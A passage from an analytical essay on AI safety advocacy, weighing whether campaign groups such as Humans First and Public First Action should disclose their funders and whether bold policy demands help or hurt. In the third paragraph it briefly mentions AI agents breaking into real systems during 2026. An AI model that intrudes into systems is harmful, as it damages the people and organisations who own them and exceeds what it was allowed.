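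Advocates of candour argue that a tie does more damage if a group hides it and someone else reveals it. Politico's report on the fellowships and the attack on Humans First both treated the connection itself as the scandal. But disclosure does not prevent attacks, since the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047 openly and was still attacked. Humans First seems to have suffered more from such attacks, but it was also recruiting among Trump's supporters, who had more reason to object to the connection.

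The same problem could now arise on a larger scale. Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety rules, says it has raised $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). It works through separate political committees for Republicans and Democrats. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* objects that Public First Action has given such committees at least $5.5 million without naming the donors, while demanding transparency from AI companies. This criticism comes from a friendly source, given who funds Transformer.

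Whether to ask openly for strong measures is a separate question from whether to disclose donors, since a group can do either without the other. Advocates of boldness can cite September 2026, when Amodei's proposal for slowing AI down came within days of blunt warnings from Coxon and Hubinger. Burnham called it "unbelievable" how fast the issue had gained attention since July. But AI agents were breaking into real systems during the same months, which would have attracted attention anyway. The radical flank experiments don't clearly favour boldness or caution.

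The evidence for disclosing ties is better, mainly because ties are hard to keep secret. Incorporation papers are public, Open Philanthropy listed its grants, and reporters connected Humans First to the center within weeks. But if the group's website had named its founders and lender from the start, some conservatives, perhaps including Kremer, might never have joined.
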